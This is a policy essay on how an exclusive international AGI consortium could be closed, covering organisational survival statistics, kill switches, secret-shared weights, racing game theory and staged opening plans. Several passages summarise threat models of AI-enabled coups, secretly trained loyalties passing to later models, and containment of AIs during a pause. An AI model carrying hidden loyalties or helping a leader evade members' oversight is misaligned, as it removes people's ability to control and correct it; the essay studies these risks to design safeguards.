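If the consortium closed, its staff would lose their jobs and its managers would lose a unique position in the world. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) describes how officials keep an organisation alive by brokering compromises when members quarrel, playing members off against one another, and recruiting friendly governments and charities. Under Forethought's draft, the consortium would hire one or more companies to build the models, and those companies would want to keep their exclusive contract.

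Some members would gain as much as the staff from keeping the monopoly. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the United States would have reason to join because it would largely control the monopoly and could use it to entrench its dominance in AI. The United States would have the same reason to extend the monopoly when it was due to end.

The consortium would supply most of the evidence about the danger, so its managers could argue for another term whether they had a quiet year, as proof that the ban was working, or a serious accident, as proof that the danger remained. They might be sincere. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal channel for technical staff to resolve disagreements with managers, with a representative to protect their anonymity. She also suggests whistleblower protection for disclosures that staff reasonably believe would make a catastrophe less likely. An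 international consortium would have to extend this protection to staff who think managers are exaggerating the danger.

An organisation that has finished its task can look for another. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) reports that states often find new uses for an organisation because its procedures and command structure are still valuable, and that officials encourage them to do so. NATO took on crisis management after the Cold War and ran military operations from the Western Balkans to Afghanistan. New missions can be worthwhile. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade, but *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) reports that it developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. If the consortium proposed a new task, members should ask whether it would need to keep its monopoly to do it. It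 might need to for defending against rogue AI, but not for medical research.

Renewal can become routine because each vote concerns only the next few years, and one more term usually looks safer than closure. If members had a 10% chance of ending the monopoly at each two-year renewal, it would have an even chance of lasting about 13 years and a one in eight chance of lasting 40.

Members may also keep a consortium they dislike because nothing is ready to replace it. Dijkstra and Debre note that states put up with poor organisations when replacing them would be costly and uncertain. Exclusivity makes this worse because the ban prevents anyone else from gaining the experience needed to take over.

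### How long do international organisations last?

Political scientists have measured how long international organisations survive, but not how long exclusive powers last. Debre and Dijkstra cite a 2020 count by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, or 39%, had ceased to exist. About half of these ended within 20 years of their founding. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, but few founding treaties have an end date, so the small number is not evidence that end dates fail.

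Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that international organisations end. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s. A consortium that closed during a war would have little chance of an orderly handover.

The death rate of international organisations depends heavily on how death is defined. Debre and Dijkstra studied a sample of 150 organisations founded since 1815, each with at least three member states, a secretariat and a full meeting at least every ten years. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and nine had merged into another. That is a death rate of 24%, or 41% if replacements and mergers count as deaths, as they do in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's work. The narrower definition suits a consortium better, because a successor could inherit both the ban and the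 laboratory.

Debre and Dijkstra then used a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes the risk of death at any given age. Having more than 50 staff was the only characteristic that clearly lowered that risk throughout an organisation's life. For the period since 1945, their full model gives a coefficient of −2.22, so

risk for a large organisation / risk for a small one = e^(−2.22) ≈ 0.11.

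If a small organisation had a 2% chance of ceasing to exist each year, a similar large one would have about a 0.2% chance. The small one would then have a 55% chance of surviving 30 years, and the large one 94%.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.59. Data from 1815 onwards give a ratio of 0.23. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff, which could exaggerate the link between small size and death. Powerful states may also give more staff to the organisations they most want to keep. Even so, only four large organisations in the sample died. The League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's trade organisation ended after major upheavals. The fourth, a computing body, faced rapid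 change in its field and competition from UNESCO.

Debre and Dijkstra found that flexible treaties made no clear difference to whether international organisations survived. They counted sunset clauses as a form of flexibility, in the same category as rules for amending a treaty, so their result cannot show whether a sunset clause on its own helps to close an organisation. They also found that organisations that decide by majority were more likely than others to end in their first ten years or so, and less likely afterwards. A consortium that can easily reach decisions by majority vote might therefore be harder to close after its early years.

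In their later study, Dijkstra and Debre found that 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. They classed an organisation as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a substantial staff. One of the 21 major organisations that died was the International Refugee Organization, which states dissolved in 1952 when they no longer saw a need for it. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, took over many of its activities. The General Assembly gave UNHCR a three-year mandate, kept extending it, and removed the time limit in 2003.

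Gray studied the records of 70 international economic organisations from 1948 to 2013 and added a category, "zombies", for those that stay open without making progress. She used a standard model that predicts trade between countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. If an organisation was still active but its members traded less than the model predicted, she classed it as a zombie. About 52% were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead. Trade is a crude measure, since an organisation that fails to increase it may be useful in other ways.

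A zombie trade organisation does limited harm, because countries can trade without it. But if the consortium stopped making progress while the ban remained in force, nobody else could lawfully do its work. In a recent policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, which could help members notice such a decline. This comparison would not help them recognise a consortium that was still active but no longer necessary.

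### Two powers that lasted and two that ended

The UN General Assembly created UNRWA, its agency for Palestinian refugees, in December 1949. Under the founding resolution, direct relief was to stop by the end of 1950 unless the Assembly decided otherwise, but the Assembly has repeatedly renewed the agency's mandate since then. In December 2025 it extended the mandate to June 2029 by 151 votes to 10, according to the UN's record of the vote.

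UNRWA has lasted mainly because there is still no political settlement for the refugees, and the agency provides aid, schooling and healthcare to 2.6 million people. It also has no willing successor. A review for the UN Secretary-General recommended transferring its responsibilities to the countries where the refugees live, but a speaker for those countries objected that they already carried most of the burden, according to a UN (2025) meeting summary.

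American national emergencies show how little effort renewal can take. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a committee found that emergencies from as early as 1933 were still in force. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. President Carter declared one in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since, and it has become part of the legal basis for sanctions.

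Emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act expire, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, can extend them with a signature. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto its decision. In 2019 President Trump twice vetoed resolutions to end his emergency on the Mexican border, and Congress failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, with a resolution that President Biden signed.

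The Civil Aeronautics Board closed, although it was never meant to be temporary. From 1938 it decided which American airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, and in four decades it admitted no new major national airline. It did not control flights within a single state, so people could compare fares with and without it. Airlines flying only within California or Texas often charged about half as much for similar distances. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as chairman, and Kahn argued that the board should give up its control over fares and routes.

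Congress passed a law in 1978 that removed the board's powers in stages. Its authority over routes ended in 1981, its authority over domestic fares ended in 1983, and the board closed at the start of 1985. The Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties. A separate agency already regulated safety, so Congress could end the economic controls without weakening safety rules.

The Patriot Act of 2001 gave American investigators new surveillance powers, some with an end date. Congress extended these several times, but on 15 March 2020 three powers lapsed: one for obtaining business records, one for following a suspect who changes phones, and one, added later, for suspects with no known link to a foreign group. The House and Senate passed different bills to restore them, Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the matter. A government oversight board had reported that a phone-records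 programme under the first power cost $100 million in four years and led to one significant investigation. The lapse was less disruptive because investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun earlier.

Four cases chosen for their outcomes can't prove what makes a power end, but their differences are informative. The surveillance powers lapsed because several bodies had to agree to continue them, whereas a president can renew an emergency alone. Congress had to act to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers, and it did so with cheap flights as evidence and other agencies ready to take over the necessary work. UNRWA has no comparable replacement.

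Under the ban, members of an AGI consortium would have no equivalent of California's airlines, so they would have to rely on trials with outside teams. They should also keep safety inspection in a separate body from the start, so that closing the laboratory would not end inspection too.

### What AGI changes

An ordinary organisation needs people's cooperation to defy its members. If the Civil Aeronautics Board had kept setting fares after 1985, airlines would have ignored it and the Treasury would have stopped paying its staff.

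*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to go along with them, and enough refusals can make a coup fail. AI systems that did this work would refuse only if their developers had built them to. The paper, which Forethought also published, describes three dangers:

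- leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them and obey unlawful orders;
- someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI that seems to serve everyone, and it could pass to later models that the AI helps to create;
- a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at cyberattacks, weapons development, strategy or persuasion.

The consortium exists to have exclusive access to the model. With the help of only a handful of people, a director who wanted to stay in power could have thousands of copies of the model search for weaknesses in members' computer networks and prepare a tailored argument for each government. If the director also controlled the records of what the copies did, other staff might not notice.

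The consortium would still start without an army, on territory its members controlled. It would be much more dangerous if it allied with a state that had its own army and territory, such as the United States, which MacAskill's kill switches are meant to restrain.

Members could also lose control without a coup. If their hospitals, banks and air defences came to depend on the consortium's models, a vote to close it would threaten those services. Its leaders could then stay in charge by making an orderly handover slow and difficult. Members could reduce this dependence by requiring essential services to keep a working substitute, such as an older model they run themselves.

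### Keeping the power to close it

Members need safeguards that work even if the consortium's leaders, or one powerful state, refuse to cooperate. The simplest is a kill switch that cuts power to a data centre. Forethought's proposal does not specify how many of the nine founding members must agree to use one.

The table compares three rules, using invented figures. It assumes each founder has a 2% chance each year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason and a 60% chance of acting in time in a real emergency.

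| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of an unjustified shutdown in a year | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 17% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.06% | 97.5% |
| 6 of 9 | Almost zero | 48% |

On these figures, requiring three founders is clearly best. But the calculation assumes that the founders decide independently, and close allies might all believe the same false report or yield to the same threat. A two-thirds rule suits ordinary major decisions but would be a poor choice for an emergency brake.

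Even a successful shutdown would interrupt every service that used the models, and could leave members without their best defence against a rival's AI. Hackers might trigger the shutdown switches. Engineers could make the switches harder to attack by using simple hardware with no network connection, but would still have to test them regularly, which would interrupt work. A host government could send troops to disconnect a switch on its territory. This is a good reason to spread the data centres across countries, although the half in the United States could be enough to run a powerful model.

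Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders addresses a different problem, which is that someone could move the model somewhere without a switch. Secret sharing, an existing cryptographic method, fits MacAskill's two-thirds rule. It can split a key into nine parts so that any six restore it but five reveal nothing about it.

This protects a stored model much better than a running one, because a computer usually has to decrypt the weights to use them. Whoever controls the data centre might then copy them or keep the model running. Special chips could keep the decrypted weights hidden and erase them unless six founders renewed their approval, perhaps every month. Members would need to trust the chips' makers, and an attack that prevented four founders from responding would stop the project. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to respond, at least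 four would fail to respond at 0.8% of the monthly deadlines, or about once in ten years.

The two safeguards are more powerful together because three founders could shut the consortium down and four could then keep it shut by withholding their parts of the key. Those four could also use that power to demand concessions, so the treaty should say how long a shutdown may last before members vote.

Members could instead control the consortium's money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and proposes selling equity in stages to pay for successive runs. Investors who lost confidence could refuse to fund the next one. But running an existing model costs much less than training a new one, and a consortium with AGI could earn a great deal by selling its services. Funding would give members little control unless the treaty required the consortium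 to hand that income over to them and ask them for a budget.

Withholding money can weaken an organization without closing it, as happened with UNRWA. The United States, its largest donor, stopped funding it in 2018, and the agency stayed open by persuading other governments to give more, according to Debre and Dijkstra. The United States later resumed payments and stopped again in January 2024. Anews' *UNRWA chief calls for urgent funding, reform* (2026) reports that the agency saved $175 million in 2025 and still faced a $100 million shortfall for 2026. It cut its service hours by 20% and reduced local salaries, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. chief says U.N. agency for Palestinian refugees nearing 'breaking point'*, but it did not close. A consortium short of money might likewise stay open and cut spending on security or safety research, which would make it more dangerous.

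Most members would have little leverage if they threatened to leave the consortium alone. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. The departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, and many such powers later return, often after reforms. Members who wanted to close the consortium would therefore do better to act together and agree in advance on when they would stop paying.

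Controls on hardware and budgets do not protect against a disloyal model. MacAskill's draft would let a two-thirds majority set limits on the values that developers train into the AI, including a rule against loyalty to any one country or person. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to powerful AI so that none has a decisive advantage. Audits could deter crude attempts to train in a hidden loyalty, but no known test can rule out a well-hidden one. Wider access would weaken the consortium's exclusivity and make the AI easier to steal.

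All these safeguards are easiest to set up before AGI exists, while members can still overrule the consortium. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board with legal authority to block new training runs, and a plan for responding if someone inside the project tries to seize power. A consortium's members could combine the two ideas by having the board block each larger run until the founders had completed full shutdown drills, including one in which the host government pretended to resist.

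## Would members start racing before the end?

A government that cheats halfway through a ten-year ban faces the other members' response for the remaining five years. If it cheats in the last month, they have little time to respond. Members may therefore expect cheating in the last month, which gives each of them a reason to cheat the month before, and so on back towards the start.

### Why a known last round is dangerous

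Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two members choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The table shows what one member gets.

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

In the last round, a member gets more by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. In the round before, a member would hold back only to get the other to hold back later. Since both will race in the last round anyway, they race in this one too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

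Cooperation can survive if nobody knows which round is the last. Let δ be the chance of another round, and let each member restrain itself until the other races, then race forever. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

When δ is one half, the game lasts two rounds on average. In a game fixed at two rounds, the theory predicts no restraint.

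For a consortium, a round is roughly the time members need to notice a breach and respond. If exclusivity has a 20% chance of ending each year, it has an 80% chance of surviving a one-year round, well above the threshold. It has only a 41% chance of surviving a four-year round, so slow inspections could undo the benefit of an uncertain end date.

The result depends on being able to punish a member that cheats. If a successful breakout were worth 20 instead of 5, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation would rise to 89%. If a breakout made the cheating member too powerful to punish, no chance would be high enough. Mutual racing is also stable in the repeated game, so an uncertain end makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

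### What people do in experiments

Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the theory on 390 students in Los Angeles, who played for money. In some sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. In others, the students knew the number of rounds in advance, and Dal Bó matched that number to the average length of the random games. The table shows how many cooperated once they had some practice.

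| Average length | Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | Fixed | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| 2 rounds | Random | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 rounds | Fixed | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| 4 rounds | Random | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In the last round of the four-round games, students cooperated about as rarely as students who played only one round. They also cooperated less from the start than students whose games ended at random.

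Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, for which the formula above gives thresholds of 54% and 45%. When the chance of another round was 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. The threshold therefore has some predictive power, but most students failed to cooperate even when the chance of another round was high enough to sustain cooperation in theory.

Fixed endings harm cooperation less in longer games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one in which students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with the milder temptation to cheat, first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90%.

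Embrey and colleagues found that players gradually learn to cooperate up to some round and then defect. If one player expects the other to defect in round five, the best reply is to defect in round four. The first defection therefore moves earlier as players gain experience, but so slowly that first-round cooperation was still high after 30 games.

They also use a measure of how much trust cooperation requires. It compares a player who always races with one who cooperates until the other races. For the payoffs in this section and a game of H rounds, cooperating is the better of the two if the chance that the other player is also a cooperator exceeds

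1/(2H − 3).

That is 8% with eight rounds left, 20% with four, 33% with three and 100% with two. A long term is therefore fairly safe at the start, and most of the danger comes near the end.

Governments differ from these students in ways that could help or hurt cooperation. They will end an AGI monopoly only once, so they can't learn from 30 attempts, but they employ people who can reason backwards from the end without practice. They may also be able to respond within a round. In experiments where players can change their choice at any moment, they have cooperated at least as much when the end was known as when it was random, because a player who cheats gains little before the other reacts.

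### How the time to respond shrinks

The time available to answer a breach may shrink during a ban, long before its end date. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that both pause frontier development for 36 months. He presents the result as a test for agreements such as the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. The model works as follows:

1. One country is six months behind when the pause starts. If it secretly resumed work while the leader stood still, it would need 12 months to catch up. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source dries up as the gap closes.
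2. Both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore runs faster. The time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap has not changed.
3. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. These values combine the chance of surviving, a share of control over the future and the cost of development.
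4. Inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month. If they find it before it catches up, the other country restarts and both are in an open race. With w months to find it, cheating doesn't pay if 2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), which means m ≥ 0.383/w.
5. Inspection at rate m costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than an open race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
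6. The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months. The time needed to catch up falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, inspection strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

The date moves a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
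| Inspection costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. Gan lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes restraint more valuable and a breakout less tempting. With cheaper inspection, a secret project could no longer finish before the scheduled restart by month 31.8, so the game stops applying then and cooperation does not break down.

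Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that each country decides once, with no later renewal or renegotiation. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in his simulation, a leader that was overtaken would still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, because it would progress much faster than the follower after the restart.

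Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum rate of inspection, a secret project still has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it catches up. On average, a government would not gain from cheating, but one that misjudged the odds or liked to gamble might try anyway, and it would probably succeed.

Deterrence can fail if racing is very dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation for an open race with an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. In that case, the leader would rather let a cheater continue than race against it. Its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

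Shorter terms would help, on Gan's figures. In a 24-month pause, a secret project started in about month 17 or later would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. It would still gain a head start, which his payoffs do not measure. If members expected to renew the pause, they would have to plan for the longer period.

### A consortium is not a two-country pause

In Gan's pause nobody trains stronger models, whereas the consortium normally would. In his model, a follower can never overtake a leader that progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research, and the leader needs only about 0.9% of its computing power to keep that pace. A consortium that kept working slowly could therefore stay ahead of a lone cheat, though at that pace its lead would eventually become too small to leave much time for a response. If members stopped the consortium's training because a renewal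 vote had failed, its models would stop improving and the situation would be much closer to Gan's pause.

A member's secret national project could start with many of the consortium's methods, because the member would have sent staff and delegates there. A host country might not need to catch up at all, because it could seize a data centre with the model running inside. The other members might then have days to respond instead of months.

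In a larger group of nine founders, members could share the cost of inspection, and a single cheat would face eight opponents. But each of the eight might wait for the others to respond, because a response would also hurt whoever imposed it, and several members could break out together. Countries that had closed their own laboratories would start further behind. That would give the other members more time at first, but it would also give those countries a strong reason to prepare before the consortium ends.

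### Preparing without breaking the rules

Members could get ahead without cheating, because most of the preparation that Finke expects before a known expiry date would be legal under a ban on large training runs.

Chips would be the most important stockpile. A company can buy them to serve customers with permitted models and switch them to training on the day the ban ends. In his paper on risk limits, Gan shows why inspectors might see nothing unusual. If computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the original research path with one eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest to serve customers.

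If it uses half of its chips, as before, progress after the ban could be extremely fast. Gan assumes that, without a pause, a leading country needs 18 months to get from AI that automates the programming behind AI research to AI that outperforms top human scientists. After a pause of d months at the start of that period, his model gives a time of

t = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1) × e^(−γd)],

where γ = ln 2/12, because research capacity doubles each year.

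| Length of the pause | Months needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 1 year | 11.2 |
| 2 years | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 1.0 |

The last two rows extend the formula beyond the dates that Gan reports. Computing power might grow more slowly if nobody could train frontier models with it. But if it kept doubling, a five-year ban could end with a jump that took a month, leaving inspectors and safety researchers almost no time to react. If members froze the stock of chips during the ban, the jump would still take 18 months.

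Data centres offer a smaller advantage. Even at the fastest construction speed so far, a member that had one ready would start about four months before a member that waited. That alone could more than halve the seven-month American lead over China that Finke assumes if China had prepared, or extend it to almost a year if the United States had.

Governments could also recruit mathematicians and engineers, who could work on permitted models until the ban ended. Consortium staff whose contracts were about to expire would be especially valuable. Non-compete clauses would slow this hiring only if the members' own courts enforced them against their governments' wishes.

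New ideas are the hardest kind of preparation to monitor. Researchers can develop training methods on small models and keep the methods secret until they can use them on large ones. Unpublished methods would become more valuable as the consortium's end approached, so companies and governments would probably publish less. Safety research could suffer too, because many discoveries help make models both safer and more capable.

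An honest member would take many of the same steps as an aggressive one, if only to avoid being left behind. Other members could not easily tell the difference, so they would prepare as well. Each member would want to start slightly before the others, like the players who learned to defect one round earlier.

### The last days of the naval limits

Navies prepared in this way in the 1930s. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan accepted a limit of three fifths of the British and American battleship tonnage. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. In a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed not to start any new battleships until the end of 1936 and to limit their smaller warships.

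Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to end it. Japan, which wanted naval equality, gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty ended on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed.

Japan had already built ships that it could upgrade later. Its Mogami-class cruisers, the first of which entered service in 1935, carried 6.1-inch guns to comply with the London limits. Their hulls had room for larger turrets, and the navy fitted 8-inch guns after the limits expired. Japan also built submarine support ships that its shipyards could convert into aircraft carriers. Meanwhile, its designers worked on a battleship far larger than the treaty allowed.

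Britain ordered two battleships in July 1936 and began building both on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired. The United States started its first new battleship that October. In November, Japan started the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns.

Finke calls the Washington treaty a relative success, although he notes that several parties broke it in letter or in spirit. The three largest navies respected the ban on starting new battleships until its last day. Before then, they designed ships, placed orders and built hulls with room for bigger guns, most of which was legal. The treaty's end was hardly the main cause of the war that followed, since Japan's ambitions in Asia already put it in conflict with the other powers.

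Governments had more time to react to battleships than they would have with AI. The first of the two British ships took almost four years to complete, so two years' notice was about half the time needed to build it. The same notice would be six times the construction time of the fastest-built frontier data centre.

### Can members make the end less tempting?

An uncertain date helps only if it has no known upper limit. Suppose members agreed to choose the end at random from the years 2033 to 2036. Everyone would know that 2036 was the last possible year, so they would expect racing then and, by backward induction, in the earlier years too. The consortium could avoid a final date by ending exclusivity when a certifier finds that the conditions are met. But members would follow the test results, and those with the best access to the laboratory would see the end coming first. The consortium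 should therefore release important results to all members at the same time.

Once the certifier made its finding, members would know the end was near. A short interval between the finding and the opening would give them less time to prepare to race, but it would also give licensing authorities less time to get ready. Those authorities should be ready before the certifier rules, as the conditions on governance would require.

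If the training limit rises in steps, a member gains less by cheating before each increase. In the simple game, if the payoff from racing alone were 3.5 instead of 5, members would cooperate as long as the chance of another round was at least 20%. Members can also punish a country that breaks the rules by denying it the next increase. That punishment isn't available after the last step, so the last step should be small.

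Inspection that continues after the ban has a similar effect. If a government cheated during the ban, inspectors could still discover it afterwards, and the government might lose its licence or its supply of chips. Inspectors could also tell members what their rivals were building. Britain, France and the United States lacked this information in February 1938, when they asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused, and that June the three countries raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

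Inspectors would have to discover secret projects at a faster rate as the ban went on. In Gan's example, the required rate rises by about 70% in the first 18 months, so a fixed inspection budget would become inadequate even if every member complied. Limiting the total stock of chips would partly reduce the need for stronger inspection, but companies would lose capacity for ordinary services.

### When fear makes restraint selfish

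All of this assumes that states gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, which may be false for superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if its government is afraid enough of losing control of AI.

For example, suppose the payoffs are those at the start of this section, any race carries the 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe lowers each member's payoff by 20. A member that races alone then expects 5 − (0.15 × 20) = 2, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. Neither member gains by cheating on a restrained partner, even in a known last round, so backward induction no longer rules out cooperation. Restraint is selfish in this sense whenever the loss from a catastrophe is greater than about 13.

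Fear does not settle the matter, because a member that expects the other to race still does better by racing too, with −2 instead of −3. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". They identify three others:

- in "Safe Harmony", both states prefer to pause whatever the other does;
- in "Preemption", both race, which is most likely when they are nearly equal;
- in "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind races.

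Restraint is possible in more cases if winning brings a smaller advantage or if states are moderately uncertain about who could win. A consortium could reduce the advantage by promising every member a share of the benefits, including after exclusivity ends. But in Gan's high-risk case, fear also makes the leader reluctant to respond to a breakout, and a less fearful rival could exploit that reluctance.

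Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing. They cite statements by researchers and company leaders, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The statements and poll are also weak evidence about the governments that would make the decision, especially China's.

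How much members feared the technology would also depend on why exclusivity ended. If the ban expired on a fixed date while alignment was still unsolved, members might be frightened enough to restrain themselves without it. If it ended because the certifier had found the technology safe, members would be much less afraid and have more reason to race. They would then depend more on licences and inspections, most of all if the certifier was wrong.

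## How could development be opened in stages?

Members could avoid the danger of opening everything on one day by giving up parts of the monopoly at different times. They could decide separately when to let outsiders use the consortium's models, share its safety methods, release its model weights, raise the compute limit for outsiders, and license new developers. For example, a hospital can use a model without permission to train one, and a licensed developer can train its own model without access to the consortium's weights.

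### What members could take back

The table runs from the easiest to the hardest to reverse.

| What opens | How members could reverse it | What they could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the consortium's models | Close the accounts | Answers that users saved, and models that others trained on those answers |
| Licences for named developers | Suspend the licence and shut down the data centre | What the developer's staff have learned |
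| A higher compute limit for everyone | Lower it again | Models already trained, unless inspectors find every copy |
| Safety methods | Stop publishing new ones | Everything already published |
| Model weights | No reliable way | Every copy |

Even allowing customers to use a model cannot be fully reversed, because a developer can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The consortium could slow this by limiting each customer's queries, but closing an account would not undo distillation that had already happened.

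The order of release need not follow the table exactly. Safety methods cannot be withdrawn once published, but most would do little harm if others used them, and new developers need them before training any models. Members should therefore release these methods early, leaving out techniques that mainly make models more capable.

Model weights should be released last, if at all. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two reasons from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress: anyone who holds the weights can easily strip out the safeguards, and a secret project could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion. In the group's default forecast, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

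### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of a staged opening. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Plan A, the group of states called "the Consortium" has no monopoly on development. Existing companies keep training models and each country regulates its own, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo says in it that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. Plan A is therefore more useful as a guide to raising a limit in steps than to closing a single laboratory.

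Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the stages:

- **2029.** The United States and China agree to stop all new training runs. Data-centre owners and chip suppliers declare their stocks, and by the end of the year each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Existing models keep running. Most of the world joins.
- **2030.** Training resumes under four principles: slow down whenever safety requires it, make almost all research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible.
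- **2035.** AI matches or surpasses top human experts in every field, and the states stop making it more capable.
- **2040.** Regulators gradually loosen the requirements, and a careful rise towards superintelligence begins.

In the scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate between 2030 and 2035. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author. During the pause, huge numbers of AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. The case for safety at this stage depends mainly on keeping the AIs contained, which Alexander says would not work for a superintelligence.

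Development would move to the next stage only when people were confident in alignment. Alexander writes that people would have to be very certain that the AIs were fully aligned before giving them control of, for example, nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard, a plan that provably works. The 2040 date is not a deadline. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it, and 80,000 Hours reports that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

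However, the world may not have that long. Alexander reports the team's calculation that if China secretly kept 1.5% of its chips, it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A decade from 2029 would end at about the time of the restart. If alignment took until 2050, a hidden project could succeed while the pause was still in force. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

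Plan A spreads power by holding back the leaders and publishing their methods, so that dozens of companies in many countries catch up. The states also steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its in Mongolia, so that each side's data centres are where the other could quickly threaten them. If the deal collapses, each side is expected to destroy its own chips before the other can seize them.

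The last stage is no longer reversible, because by the time the rise to superintelligence resumes, people have handed over so many institutions to AIs that they could no longer shut the AIs down. Members of an exclusive consortium could adopt the rising ceiling and the pause without that handover.

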